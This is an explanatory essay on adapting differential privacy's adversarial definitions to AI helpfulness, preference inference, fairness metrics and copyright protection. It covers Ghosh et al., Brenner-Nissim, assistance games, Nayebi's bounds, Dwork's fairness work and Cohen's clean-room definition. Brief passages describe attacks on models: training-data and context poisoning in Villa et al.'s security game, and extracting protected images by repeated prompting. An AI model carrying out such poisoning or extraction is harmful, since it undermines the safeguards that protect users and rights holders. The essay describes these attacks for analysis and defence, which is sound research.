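Privacy research has a case where one system suits users with different aims. Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008), in *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, considered an agency that publishes a single count, such as the number of people with incomes above $100,000. To satisfy differential privacy, the agency must add noise to the count, and readers may disagree about which errors matter. One reader needs the exact figure, so all errors are equally bad, while another can accept small errors but not large ones.

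In their model, each reader has a loss function, which measures how bad an error is, and prior beliefs about the true count. The loss can take almost any form, provided that it is never negative and never falls as the answer moves further from the truth. The agency adds noise from what is known as the geometric mechanism, a whole-number version of the Laplace noise used for counts:

Pr[noise = z] = (1 − α)/(1 + α) · α^|z|,

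where α = e^−ε, so a larger α means more privacy. At α = 1/2, the published count is exactly right a third of the time, one too high a sixth of the time and one too low a sixth of the time. Each further step away from the truth halves the probability.

Readers can use what they already know to correct the published number. Suppose nine patients share a ward, and a doctor knows that an infection has reached either all of them or none, with equal chance. The published count is wrong two thirds of the time. But if the doctor treats any count of five or more as nine, and any lower count as zero, the error rate falls to α^5/(1 + α), or about 2%. The doctor also learns with near certainty whether each patient is infected, which is the same weakness that correlated records caused in the household example.

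Ghosh and colleagues proved that, after the best reinterpretation of this kind, every reader does as well as with a private method designed for that reader alone. The comparison covers methods whose output depends only on the true count. They find the best method for a known reader by minimising that reader's expected loss subject to the privacy constraints. These constraints are the same for all readers and confine the possible methods to a many-sided region. Some corner of the region is always a best choice. Relabelling the outputs of the geometric mechanism can't produce every corner, but the proof shows how to produce each one that is optimal for some reader.

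The agency therefore doesn't need to ask what its readers want. Asking would be impractical, and answering the same question separately for each reader would weaken the privacy guarantee. *Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (Gupte and Sundararajan, 2010) extended the result to cautious readers, who know only that the count lies in some range and want to limit their worst expected loss. In one of the paper's examples, a drug company knows how many people in San Diego bought its flu medicine, so it can rule out any lower number of flu cases and adjust the published count accordingly.

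This result doesn't contradict the proof about opposite preferences, because the rule about losses excludes anyone who would want the answer to be wrong. Each reader also applies their own preferences, which the agency never sees.

### Why the result stops at single counts

Brenner and Nissim (2010), in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms*, proved that the result fails for three closely related kinds of statistics: sums, tables with several categories, and two counts published together.

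Their simplest case is a database with one record, which can take the values 0, 1 or 2. It might be the number of cars that someone owns. Take α = 1/2 and two readers who both want exactly the right answer:

- Anna thinks all three values are equally likely. Her best private method reports the truth half the time and each wrong value a quarter of the time.
- Ben knows that the person owns no car or one car, and thinks these equally likely. His best private method never reports "two" and is right two thirds of the time.

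If the agency uses Anna's method, Ben sometimes receives the answer "two", which is equally likely whether the truth is zero or one, so he can only guess. Overall, he is right 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 62.5% of the time instead of 66.7%. If the agency uses Ben's method, Anna is right at most 44% of the time instead of 50%. Brenner and Nissim proved that no other private method gives both readers their best result.

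They explain the difference with a diagram that draws a line between two possible answers if changing one person's record could turn one into the other. For a count, the diagram is a chain, because changing one record changes the count by at most one. For the number of cars, the diagram is a triangle.

On a chain, every published number is closer to one of any two neighbouring answers than to the other. A published 7 favours 5 over 4 and 9 over 10, in each case by the full ratio that privacy allows. The noise therefore gives every reader as much evidence as possible, whichever two neighbouring answers they are trying to tell apart. On a triangle, each corner is equally far from the other two, so publishing it doesn't help a reader choose between them.

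Brenner and Nissim proved that no single method is optimal for all readers if the diagram contains a loop. If the diagram has branches but no loop, there is still no such method at strong levels of privacy. When α is above 1/2, which means ε is below about 0.69, only simple chains allow one.

Fernandes, McIver and Morgan (2021) later proved a similar result in *The Laplace Mechanism has optimal utility for differential privacy over continuous queries*. Their result covers answers that can be any number between 0 and 1, which also lie along a line, and uses a version of privacy that protects nearby numbers more strongly than distant ones. Ghosh and colleagues identified a limit to their own result for counts. Two readers can need different methods if they have beliefs about which particular people are in the count, and not just about its size.

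The strongest known guarantees of this kind require a true answer that every user wants to get close to, and possible answers that form a line. Asking an assistant to write a difficult letter to a landlord meets neither condition. Brenner and Nissim suggest looking for methods that are approximately optimal for approximately everyone, but leave open how to define this.

### Making the preference an input

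The best reply to the impossibility proof is to let the system's behaviour depend on the user's preference, as decryption depends on the message. In the tea example, the host could ask what the guest prefers.

No single output would be right for every message, but correct decryption doesn't require one. A similar definition of help would say that for every utility function u,

E_S(u)[u] ≥ E_B[u],

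where S(u) is what the system does when it is told u. The tea drinker gets tea and the coffee drinker gets coffee. Applying the condition to −u now gives a statement about S(−u), which is a different course of action, so the contradiction disappears.

This definition is positive, because a system that does nothing will usually fail it if the baseline is any good. It is also value-neutral, because even if an attacker chooses the most awkward u possible, a referee can calculate whether the system did well by that u without judging u itself.

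Cryptographers already use a definition like this for multiparty computation, also called secure computation. A buyer and a seller might want to know whether the buyer's highest price exceeds the seller's lowest, without revealing either price. In the ideal case, a trusted person would collect both prices, work out the answer and tell the two sides. A protocol is secure if an attacker who joins it can achieve nothing that they couldn't also achieve in the ideal case. The definition covers the correctness of the result as well as the secrecy of the inputs.

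The function is a parameter of the definition, which therefore applies equally to an auction, a vote or an unfair way of dividing an inheritance. In the 1980s, Andrew Yao, and then Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson, showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, people can securely compute any function that is feasible to compute.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986, in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips When Half the Processors Are Faulty*, that delivering the result is harder than protecting the inputs. Suppose two people who distrust each other want to flip a fair coin by exchanging messages. Each must always have a fallback result to use if the other quits. The two fallbacks are independent before the exchange, so they agree only half the time, but by the end they must always agree. With r rounds of messages, some single message must therefore raise the chance of agreement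 by roughly 1/r or more. Whoever learns the likely result first at that point can quit if they don't like it, which biases the other person's coin. More rounds make the bias smaller but can't remove it.

Security definitions for two parties therefore often let an attacker prevent the honest party from getting any result. If most participants are honest, suitable protocols can guarantee that the honest ones receive their results, and later researchers found some functions that two parties can compute fairly without an honest majority. Cleve's limit arises because a party can protect a secret by refusing to reveal it, but whether it receives a result depends on what others do, which has nothing to do with values.

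### Learning the preference from behaviour

People using secure computation enter their inputs directly, but nobody can enter a complete utility function, so an AI system has to infer what the user wants from what the user says and does. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley modeled this problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a preference that only the human knows. The robot starts with a range of possible preferences and learns from the human's actions. Later writers call this an assistance game.

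The user's preference is a variable here, as the message is in encryption. Stuart Russell, one of the authors, gives an example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot considers all values of θ equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

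Suppose θ is 0.52, so Harriet very slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot concludes that she likes paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. She does better by making one of each if the robot interprets this as a sign of near-indifference, because it then makes 50 of each, for a total value of 51.

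The robot can infer what Harriet wants from her choice only if it knows how she chooses. If she chooses two paperclips, the right inference depends on whether she is teaching the robot or working alone. An adversarial definition of help would also depend on a model of how people choose. An attacker could pick any u, a simulated person H(u) could act on it, and a referee could score the system's response by u. Everything in that game can be checked, but the guarantee applies only to people who behave like H.

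Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed how much depends on H in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose a man who says he is dieting eats cake every evening. He may want cake and be good at getting what he wants. He may want to avoid cake and be so bad at it that he always does the opposite. Or he may not care and eat out of habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour. In general, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the observer can't distinguish u from −u.

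Choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that some absurd accounts of what a person wants are nearly as simple as any account can be. For example, the claim that a person wants to do everything he does adds almost nothing to a description of his actions. They argue that a sensible account is probably more complicated, because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes.

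People nevertheless work out each other's wishes every day, usually well enough, because they share assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, such as that a chess player who blunders was trying to win. An AI system could use the same assumptions, and in many ordinary tasks they may be good enough. Cryptography also relies on assumptions, such as that large numbers are hard to factor. A fast factoring method would refute that assumption, but nothing the man does at the table can refute the claim that he wants the cake. Asking him doesn't remove the problem, because his answer is more behaviour, and the observer still has to decide whether he is sincere and knows what he wants.

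### The cost of communicating many values

Even people and machines that reason perfectly and want to understand each other would have to exchange a lot of information. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper for the AAAI conference of January 2026. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until they approximately agree about M objectives. He proved that in the worst case they need at least on the order of

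M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, where ε is the disagreement they tolerate. The bound holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power, and for every way of organising the conversation.

This bound is small when there are few agents and objectives. For one person, one AI system, ten objectives and a tolerance of one in a thousand, it is around 400 bits, ignoring constant factors, or about fifty characters of text. Nayebi's stronger bounds also depend on D, the number of different situations in which the agents have to agree. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the number of bits required grows in proportion to M · N² · D. If thirty yes-or-no features distinguish the situations, D is about a billion, and the same pair of agents needs around 43 billion bits. Each additional feature doubles the amount. For agents with limited computing power that learn by sampling situations,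 the worst-case requirement grows exponentially in D and soon becomes infeasible.

Nayebi concludes that nobody can align a system to all human values, and that developers should choose a small set. The set he proposes mainly concerns keeping an AI system under human control.

The conclusion is stronger than the bounds support, because they describe the worst case, in which knowing the judgement about one situation doesn't help predict the next. Real preferences have more structure. For example, someone who objects to cruelty in one setting usually objects to it in others. Developers also train language models on trillions of words, which already contain a great deal about what people value. The training data still has to supply the missing information, but people wouldn't need to provide it all again in conversation. The bounds do establish that leaving u as a variable requires additional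 information, and that the amount depends on how varied the possible preferences are. In encryption, the sender only has to provide the message, so the amount of information required is the message's length.

### Replacing the preference with a test

Developers could avoid inferring preferences by adopting a test for good answers. Villa and colleagues build two games on one such test, φ.

In the completeness game, which has no attacker, a system is p-complete if its answer passes φ with probability at least p for every feasible method of choosing requests without looking at the trained model. One such method is to ask for the factors of an enormous number. No known model could find them, so a high p is possible only if φ sometimes accepts "I don't know". Whoever writes φ has to decide when to accept that answer.

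The full version of the security game lets an attacker do up to four things: see the trained model, question it, plant material in its training data, and plant material in the background to a request. A separate test rules out trivial wins, such as teaching the model that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

Villa and colleagues also prove a composition theorem, which lets developers divide φ into parts. One system proposes answers and a second accepts or rejects them. The proposer might be responsible for helpfulness and the checker for harmlessness. If their completeness rates are p₁ and p₂, the combined rate is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This lower bound is 93% for rates of 95% and 98%, but zero for rates of 60% and 40%.

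Failure rates under attack add up in the same way. Suppose an attacker can raise the proposer's failure rate from 5% to 12% and the checker's from 2% to 5%. The combined system then fails at most 17% of the time. Engineers can therefore test the two simpler parts to put an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate.

However, the proof is only a sketch, and it appears to omit a case. Suppose the proposer writes an answer that is helpful but dangerous, and the checker correctly rejects it. The checker can't write a helpful answer to replace it, so the user receives an empty reply. Each part has passed its own test, but the combined system has failed because the user got no help. The stated bound therefore also requires either that φ accepts an empty reply or that the proposer rarely writes anything the checker should reject.

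The larger limitation, which Villa and colleagues acknowledge, is that φ cannot be implemented, so nobody can run either game as written. The theorem shows how failure rates combine, but not how to measure them. Developers can substitute human raters for φ, but the resulting figures measure what those raters approved of.

### Does confidential training data make a model useless?

The conflict Villa and colleagues report between training-data confidentiality and usefulness depends on how strict the confidentiality is. They measure confidentiality with the game in which an attacker guesses which of two candidate items was in the training set. The attacker's advantage, a, is how far the success rate exceeds one half.

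Their proof uses a model that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs:

1. Start with n correctly labelled photographs, and swap the label on one photograph at a time until every label is wrong.
2. Each swap changes one training item. If the attacker's advantage is at most a, one swap can change the probability of the model's answer to a new photograph by at most 2a.
3. A model trained on the original labels gives the correct name with probability p. A model trained on the swapped labels should learn the swapped names equally well, so it gives the original name with probability 1 − p.
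4. The n swaps together have to account for the difference, so p − (1 − p) ≤ 2na, which gives

p ≤ 1/2 + na.

How much this limits accuracy depends on a:

| Photographs | Attacker's advantage | Highest accuracy the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 50.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 100% (no limit) |

The claim is correct for the tiny advantages that cryptographers allow in encryption, where the model can do barely better than a coin flip. But the bound gives no guarantee once a reaches 1/(2n), and the values of ε that people use in differential privacy are usually far larger than that.

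Confidentiality and accuracy can coexist at such values. Suppose, for example, that existing software sorts the photographs into two groups, and training only has to determine which group to call "cat". The trainer counts how many of the 1,000 labels support one naming, adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.1, and adopts that naming if the result is above 500. One photograph changes the count by at most one, so the procedure is differentially private, and an attacker can identify a training item at most 52.5% of the time. If all the labels are correct, the trainer picks the wrong naming only if the noise exceeds 500, and the probability of that is less than one in 10^21. With the right naming, the model is as accurate as the sorting software.

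Learning to sort the photographs privately is harder, but possible in principle. *What Can We Learn Privately?*, a 2008 paper by Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, showed that a private method can choose a nearly optimal rule from any finite list, given enough data and unlimited computing time.

The conflict remains for facts that appear in only one training item. Suppose a single document records whether a patient has a disease, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. At ε = 0.1, nobody who questions the model can then determine the answer correctly more than 52.5% of the time. This limit protects confidentiality as intended, and it is a failure of helpfulness only if the person asking is the patient's doctor.

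## What happened when the privacy definition was carried over to fairness and copyright?

Researchers have adapted differential privacy to fairness and copyright protection, two goals that involve human judgement. The mathematical inequality carried over in both cases, but someone still had to decide which people are alike and which works are too similar. A technical flaw unrelated to values also let the copyright definition accept models that could reproduce their training data word for word.

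### Treating similar people similarly

In 2010 the Wall Street Journal described an advertising network that tracked people online and sorted them into 66 groups. A credit card company used the groups to decide which cards to show new visitors. One worry was steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse offers.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a definition of fairness for such decisions, which is that people who are similar for the task at hand should have similar chances of each outcome. Their definition needs a metric, d(x, y), which gives the distance between any two people on a scale from 0 to 1. A procedure M, which may use randomness, is fair if for every two people x and y

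D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the largest gap between the two people's chances of any event. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 60% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%. At distance 0, their chances must be equal.

The condition rules out sharp cut-offs. A bank that approves everyone with a credit score of 700 and rejects everyone with 699 gives two nearly identical people a 100% and a 0% chance of approval. To comply, it would have to use a lottery for scores near the threshold, with the odds of approval rising gradually with the score.

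The definition generalises differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues also give a version that compares probabilities by their ratio, so that no outcome may be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. If x and y are data sets instead of people, and the distance between them is ε times the number of records in which they differ, this version is exactly differential privacy.

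Some of the theory carries over too. If a classification is fair, any decision a company bases on it alone is also fair. As with privacy, a useless system can satisfy the definition. A bank that rejects everybody gives all applicants the same chance, so fairness in this sense is a negative property. Usefulness comes from a separate loss function, in which the company specifies how bad each possible decision would be. A standard optimisation method then finds the fair procedure with the lowest expected loss.

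### The judgement inside the metric

The contentious judgements are all in the metric. Dwork and colleagues say it should ideally capture the truth about who is similar, and otherwise the best approximation that society can agree on. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. They also say that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available is one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

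In university admissions, the choice of metric affects which applicants count as similar. One official might measure the distance between applicants by their test scores. Another might object that scores understate the potential of students who lacked resources, and count the strongest students from a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest from other groups, even if their scores differ. Dwork and colleagues describe the second approach as one philosophy behind affirmative action. Their method works with either metric and cannot determine which official is right.

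*Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) calls the definition appealing but makes the same complaint, that it leaves open what it means for people to be similar. It mentions computer scientist Christina Ilvento's proposal to consult a human arbiter on that question.

For a bank with 1,000 applicants, the arbiter would have to compare 499,500 pairs, whereas measuring the distance between two data sets in differential privacy requires only counting records. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) expect that a good metric may need human input and often won't be a simple function of the data that the algorithm sees. They also note that a sample of comparisons can never guarantee fairness for every pair, so they look for a weaker guarantee.

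Even with an agreed metric, the definition permits some forms of discrimination. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which most of a minority have low credit scores:

| | Low scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|
| Minority (1,000 people) | 900 | 100 |
| Majority (9,000 people) | 900 | 8,100 |

If the metric rates people with low scores as similar to each other and very different from people with high scores, a prejudiced lender could show everyone with a low score an insulting advertisement. The lender would treat similar people identically but drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority.

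Statistical parity, the obvious remedy, requires both groups to receive each outcome at the same rate, but on its own it allows other abuses. A firm could deliberately interview unqualified minority candidates and then cite their poor results to justify discrimination. Combining parity with the requirement to treat similar people similarly can leave a lender with no useful way to choose between applicants. If the whole minority had low scores, everyone else with a low score would need the same odds as the minority. Parity would then require people with high scores to have those odds too, so the lender could do no better than a lottery in which everyone has the same chance.

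### Fair parts, unfair whole

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that a system can be unfair even if every part of it is fair. Suppose two equally qualified people visit a website with space for one advertisement, and one of them has just become a parent. A seller of household goods bids for the parent's attention 90% of the time and for the other person's 20% of the time. That is fair for its own task if the relevant metric puts the two at least 0.7 apart. An employer bids for each of them 80% of the time, which is also fair. If the seller always outbids the employer, then

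- the parent sees the job advertisement 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of the time;
- the other person sees it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time.

The employer's metric allows no difference between them, but the gap is 56 percentage points. Dwork and Ilvento proved that such examples exist for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics and any rule for choosing between competing bids. They also cite field studies that found similar effects in real advertising.

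Differential privacy handles combination better, because the losses from several releases add up to a total that people can plan for. The fairness gap here is similarly limited to at most 0.7, the sum of the distances under the two metrics. But this limit doesn't help the parent, since nobody agreed that shopping habits could affect who hears about jobs. Adding the distances ignores the fact that the value judgement behind each metric applies to only one task.

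Separate decisions on the same task can also each satisfy a fairness metric but violate it when combined. Suppose the metric allows a gap of ten percentage points, and every college independently admits one student with probability 30% and another with probability 20%. If both apply to three colleges, their chances of at least one offer are about 66% and 49%, a gap of 17 points. Someone has to decide whether fairness applies to each college's decision or to the chance of getting into any college.

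Dwork and Ilvento propose a fix for the advertising case. The website first picks an advertiser at random, without looking at the visitor, and then lets only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. If the website picks by flipping a fair coin, both people see the job advertisement 40% of the time. But the advertising space is empty more often. The person without a child now sees some advertisement 50% of the time, down from 84%.

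### When group definitions conflict

Many fairness rules avoid the need for a metric by comparing averages across groups. These rules are easier to apply, but they can conflict with each other. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) studied the scores that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and showed that several fairness criteria for these scores cannot all hold if the groups reoffend at different rates.

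Three of the quantities at stake are

- precision, the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend;
- the miss rate, the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to rate high-risk;
- the false-positive rate, the share of people who won't reoffend but whom the score rates high-risk anyway.

It seems reasonable to ask that each be the same for every group. Suppose a score has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 30% in both of two groups, but half of group A reoffend and only a fifth of group B:

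| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly rated high-risk | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly rated high-risk | 175 | 70 |
| Don't reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

A precision of 80% means one wrong rating for every four correct ones. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more correct ratings and therefore more wrong ones, and the wrong ones fall on a smaller number of people. In general,

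false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m),

where p is the share who reoffend, v is the precision and m is the miss rate. If v and m are the same in both groups but p is not, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the score makes no wrong high-risk ratings at all or catches nobody.

In this example, people in group A who would never reoffend are four times as likely as those in group B to face any penalty that follows a high rating. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by wrongly rating 280 people in group B as high-risk instead of 70. But precision in group B would then fall to 50%, so a high rating would mean something different for each group.

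Better data or algorithms would not settle which rate matters most. In an earlier version of the paper, Chouldechova (2016) called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Aaron Roth predicts that fairness, unlike privacy, will always have several competing definitions because of conflicts like this one. His example in the getAbstract interview is that more fairness by race can mean less fairness by gender. He also says that people who discuss fairness immediately disagree about whom to protect, how much, and whether the aim is to correct a present disadvantage or a past injustice. Kearns adds that group definitions do little for individuals. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, he says, it is "cold comfort" that the bank wrongly refuses people of other races at the same rate.

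Such disagreements also arise over privacy, as the disputes over the census and households show. But Roth's contrast holds in one important respect, because a stronger fairness guarantee for one group can directly weaken the guarantee for another. Lowering ε reduces accuracy, but it strengthens the privacy guarantee for everyone in a data set.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

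Copyright looked more promising, because the law already includes a comparison. In the United States, a plaintiff claiming infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem each own the copyright in their own work.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this into a definition that they called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, they choose a "safe" model trained without access to C. The real model p is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every request x and every possible answer y,

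p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

This bounds the ratio of the real model's probability to the safe model's. Suppose the safe model has a 10^−30 chance of producing something substantially similar to a certain novel. If k = 20, the real model's chance is at most about a million times greater, or about 10^−24.

The bound is looser than differential privacy in several ways. It limits only increases in probability, and it covers only the model's outputs, so a model could store an entire novel as long as it never printed the text. Vyas and colleagues defend the looser bound by arguing that a leak of a few bits can ruin someone's privacy, for example by revealing a diagnosis, but is unlikely to infringe copyright.

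They also describe a way to build such a model without adding noise:

1. Split the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half.
2. For each possible answer, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
3. Scale the results up so that they add up to one.

Suppose a user asks for a poem about autumn. One model has seen a protected poem and recites it half the time, and otherwise writes new verse. The other has never seen the poem and always writes new verse of the same kind. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each answer leaves the protected poem with almost zero and the new verses with a total of one half. Doubling these probabilities so that they sum to one gives a model that almost always writes new verse. No answer is more than twice as likely as under the model that never saw the poem, so k = 1 for this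 request.

One awkward case arises when a user pastes in a protected text and asks the model to print it. The definition allows the copy because the safe model would print it too. Vyas and colleagues find this reasonable, since nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes a protected text into it.

### Objections from copyright law

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, answered that the law's central concern is different. Privacy methods limit how much a work can influence the output, but copyright law permits many kinds of influence and even encourages some of them. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give examples from American court cases:

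- Ideas are free. A film studio could use the plot of a play about a quarrel between a Jewish father and an Irish father whose children marry.
- So are methods. An author could explain a bookkeeping system while drawing heavily on the charts and examples in an earlier book.
- Facts are free too. A television network could use a writer's evidence and theories about the capture of the gangster John Dillinger.
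- Some copying of protected expression is lawful. The rap group 2 Live Crew took much of the lyrics and sound of "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody.

A limit on influence can block all of these. Even a model that always prints the same wholly original page can fail near access-freeness, because the safe models may be unlikely to print that page.

The definition can also be too lenient, because protected expression may reach the model through other works based on the original. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to use her portrait of the singer Prince as a reference for one illustration, and Warhol made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's pictures but not on her photograph would count as "safe" under the definition, but it could still infringe her copyright.

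Choosing different safe models doesn't easily solve the problem. Suppose a developer wants to permit parodies of a song, and so lets the song's safe model learn enough from the song to mock it. The real model must also stay close to the safe models for all other protected works. If one of those models has learned nothing from the song, it is very unlikely to produce a parody of the song, so the real model will have to suppress the parody. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that such methods can't definitively test for infringement, though they could help courts measure vague concepts such as originality.

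Aloni Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, accepts these points but thinks they address a claim that nobody made. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026), Cohen looks for conditions sufficient to prevent infringement. Such conditions may forbid some lawful uses, but they must not allow infringing ones. Cohen also agrees with a separate legal criticism by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who point out that a defendant can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. Near access-freeness therefore doesn't provide a defence once a similar output appears, so if it helps, it does so by making such outputs rare.

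### Word-for-word copying within the rules

Cohen's more damaging finding is that near access-freeness can allow the copying it was meant to prevent. In one construction, the training method indexes the training works by their unprotected ideas. If a request matches the ideas of a stored work, the model outputs that work.

Suppose a user asks the model built by the data-splitting procedure for rhyming advice about getting through life, and a Dr. Seuss book in one half of the data matches the request. The model trained on that half always prints the book. The other model has a chance of, say, 10^−30 of producing the same text by accident. For each answer, the procedure takes the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 10^−30 for the book and zero for everything else. It then scales these up to a total of one, which multiplies the book's probability by 10^30, so the combined model always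 prints the book.

This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because their procedure lets k vary with the request. Here k is about 100, so the bound allows a factor of 2^100, which is too loose to rule anything out.

Fixing k in advance doesn't help if the user can make more than one request. Suppose the safe model outputs random characters, each with probability 1/256. At k = 8, the real model can be up to 256 times as likely as the safe model to output any given character, so it can output the right one with certainty. A user who asks for character 1, character 2 and so on recovers a poem of 1,000 characters in 1,000 requests. With a smaller k, each answer can favour the right character only slightly, but the user can still recover the text by repeating the requests enough times. Differential privacy applied to training avoids this weakness because it protects the model itself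 and therefore everything that anyone can extract from it.

These constructions are artificial, and Cohen says that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But there is some experimental evidence of a real weakness. Cohen reports that Xiang Li, Qianli Shen and Kenji Kawaguchi attacked image generators by making the same request repeatedly and keeping the image closest to a protected one. When they used the protected image's original caption as the request, repetition raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64%. With specially optimised requests, it rose from 8.52% to 77.36%. They attacked a version that differs somewhat from the published algorithm, so the original may perform differently.

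### The clean room

Cohen's replacement starts from the idea that no model can stop a determined person from copying, but someone who uses a model carefully shouldn't infringe by accident. The test for a careful user comes from a practice in reverse engineering. A company making a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the original does but never shows them the original, so any similarity comes from independent work.

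The definition has three steps:

1. Choose a protected work, remove it and everything derived from it from the training data, and train the model again. This is the clean room.
2. Call a user β-blameless if, for every choice of work, the user's chance of copying in the clean room is at most β. Copying here means producing something substantially similar to the removed work, or to a protected work that was never represented in the data.
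3. Call the training method (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work.

A user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back isn't blameless, because they would copy it in the clean room too. The Dr. Seuss user would almost never produce the book in the clean room, so that user is blameless and the model fails the definition. The definition applies only to the finished work, so users can ask any number of questions and edit the answers.

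Cohen proves that differential privacy is enough to meet this definition if the training data are "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any protected work. A data set with several of Warhol's portraits of Prince would not be golden, because they all derive from one photograph.

The proof is short. In a golden data set, removing a protected work and its derivatives removes at most one item. Differential privacy then limits the real chance of copying that work to e^ε times the clean-room chance, which is at most β. Adding this up over all N protected works represented in the data, and adding β for works that are not represented, gives

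κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β,

plus N · δ if the privacy guarantee allows rare failures with probability δ. With ε = 5 and no such failures, the limits on κ are as follows:

| Protected works in the data | β = one in a billion | β = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.015% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.15% | No limit |
| 200,000 | 3% | No limit |

Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β somewhere between these two columns. In the paper's illustration, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about one in a million when N is 200,000, but the formula requires a much smaller β, about three in a billion. However, adding up the risk over every work is very pessimistic, since a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat.

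The conditions are hard to meet. Cohen considers it hopeless to collect enough golden data to train a large model from scratch, but thinks it feasible to collect tens of thousands of items, which could be enough to fine-tune an existing model. However, that model may already have memorised other works, and a user who unknowingly prompted it to reproduce one would count as blameworthy under the definition. No one, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being unduly influenced by works they know, except that they seem to manage it every day.

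### Failure or division of labour?

In each definition, the mathematics limits one quantity and people have to supply the rest:

| Definition | What the inequality limits | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The effect of one record on any result | The unit of data and ε |
| Individual fairness | The gap between two people's chances | A distance for every pair of people, for each task |
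| Near access-freeness | How much likelier an answer is than under the safe model | The safe model, k and a test of substantial similarity |
| Clean-room protection | A blameless user's chance of copying | A record of which works derive from which, and a test of substantial similarity |

A critic could say that the difficult part has just moved to the last column. One American appeals court asks whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find two works similar in their "total concept and feel", and no theorem helps a jury answer that. Cohen leaves the definition of substantial similarity to the law.

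Near access-freeness failed because its definition didn't account for everything a user could do, not because the law is vague. Cohen's constructions work even if "substantially similar" means "identical", which a computer can check. Cryptographers had made a similar mistake when they overlooked the electricity that smart cards use. Cohen could repair the definition without settling any legal question. So some of the difficulty in defining such a property is technical, and separating it from the value judgement lets researchers find and fix the errors.

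The separation can also have practical uses. Cohen proposes that a model's provider should pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Lawyers can check this by examining the data, but they could hardly reconstruct a user's state of mind. Two officials who disagree about affirmative action can each publish a metric, and anyone can then check whether a university follows the metric it adopted.

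The fairness and copyright cases are evidence against the assumption that an adversarial definition needs a value-neutral winning condition. Their definitions only need someone to make the value judgement and the referee to accept it. Neither case tests whether the method works for positive properties, because a system can satisfy either definition without doing anything useful. A bank that refuses every applicant treats them all alike, and a model that prints only blank pages copies nothing.

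How well the privacy definition carries over depends on who can judge whether two cases are alike. In copyright, courts have compared works for centuries, and people accept their decisions even when they disagree. Fairness has no comparable institution for deciding how alike two loan applicants are. Lenders use credit scores for this, but most applicants had no say in how the scores work.

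## Can harmlessness be defined as a security property?

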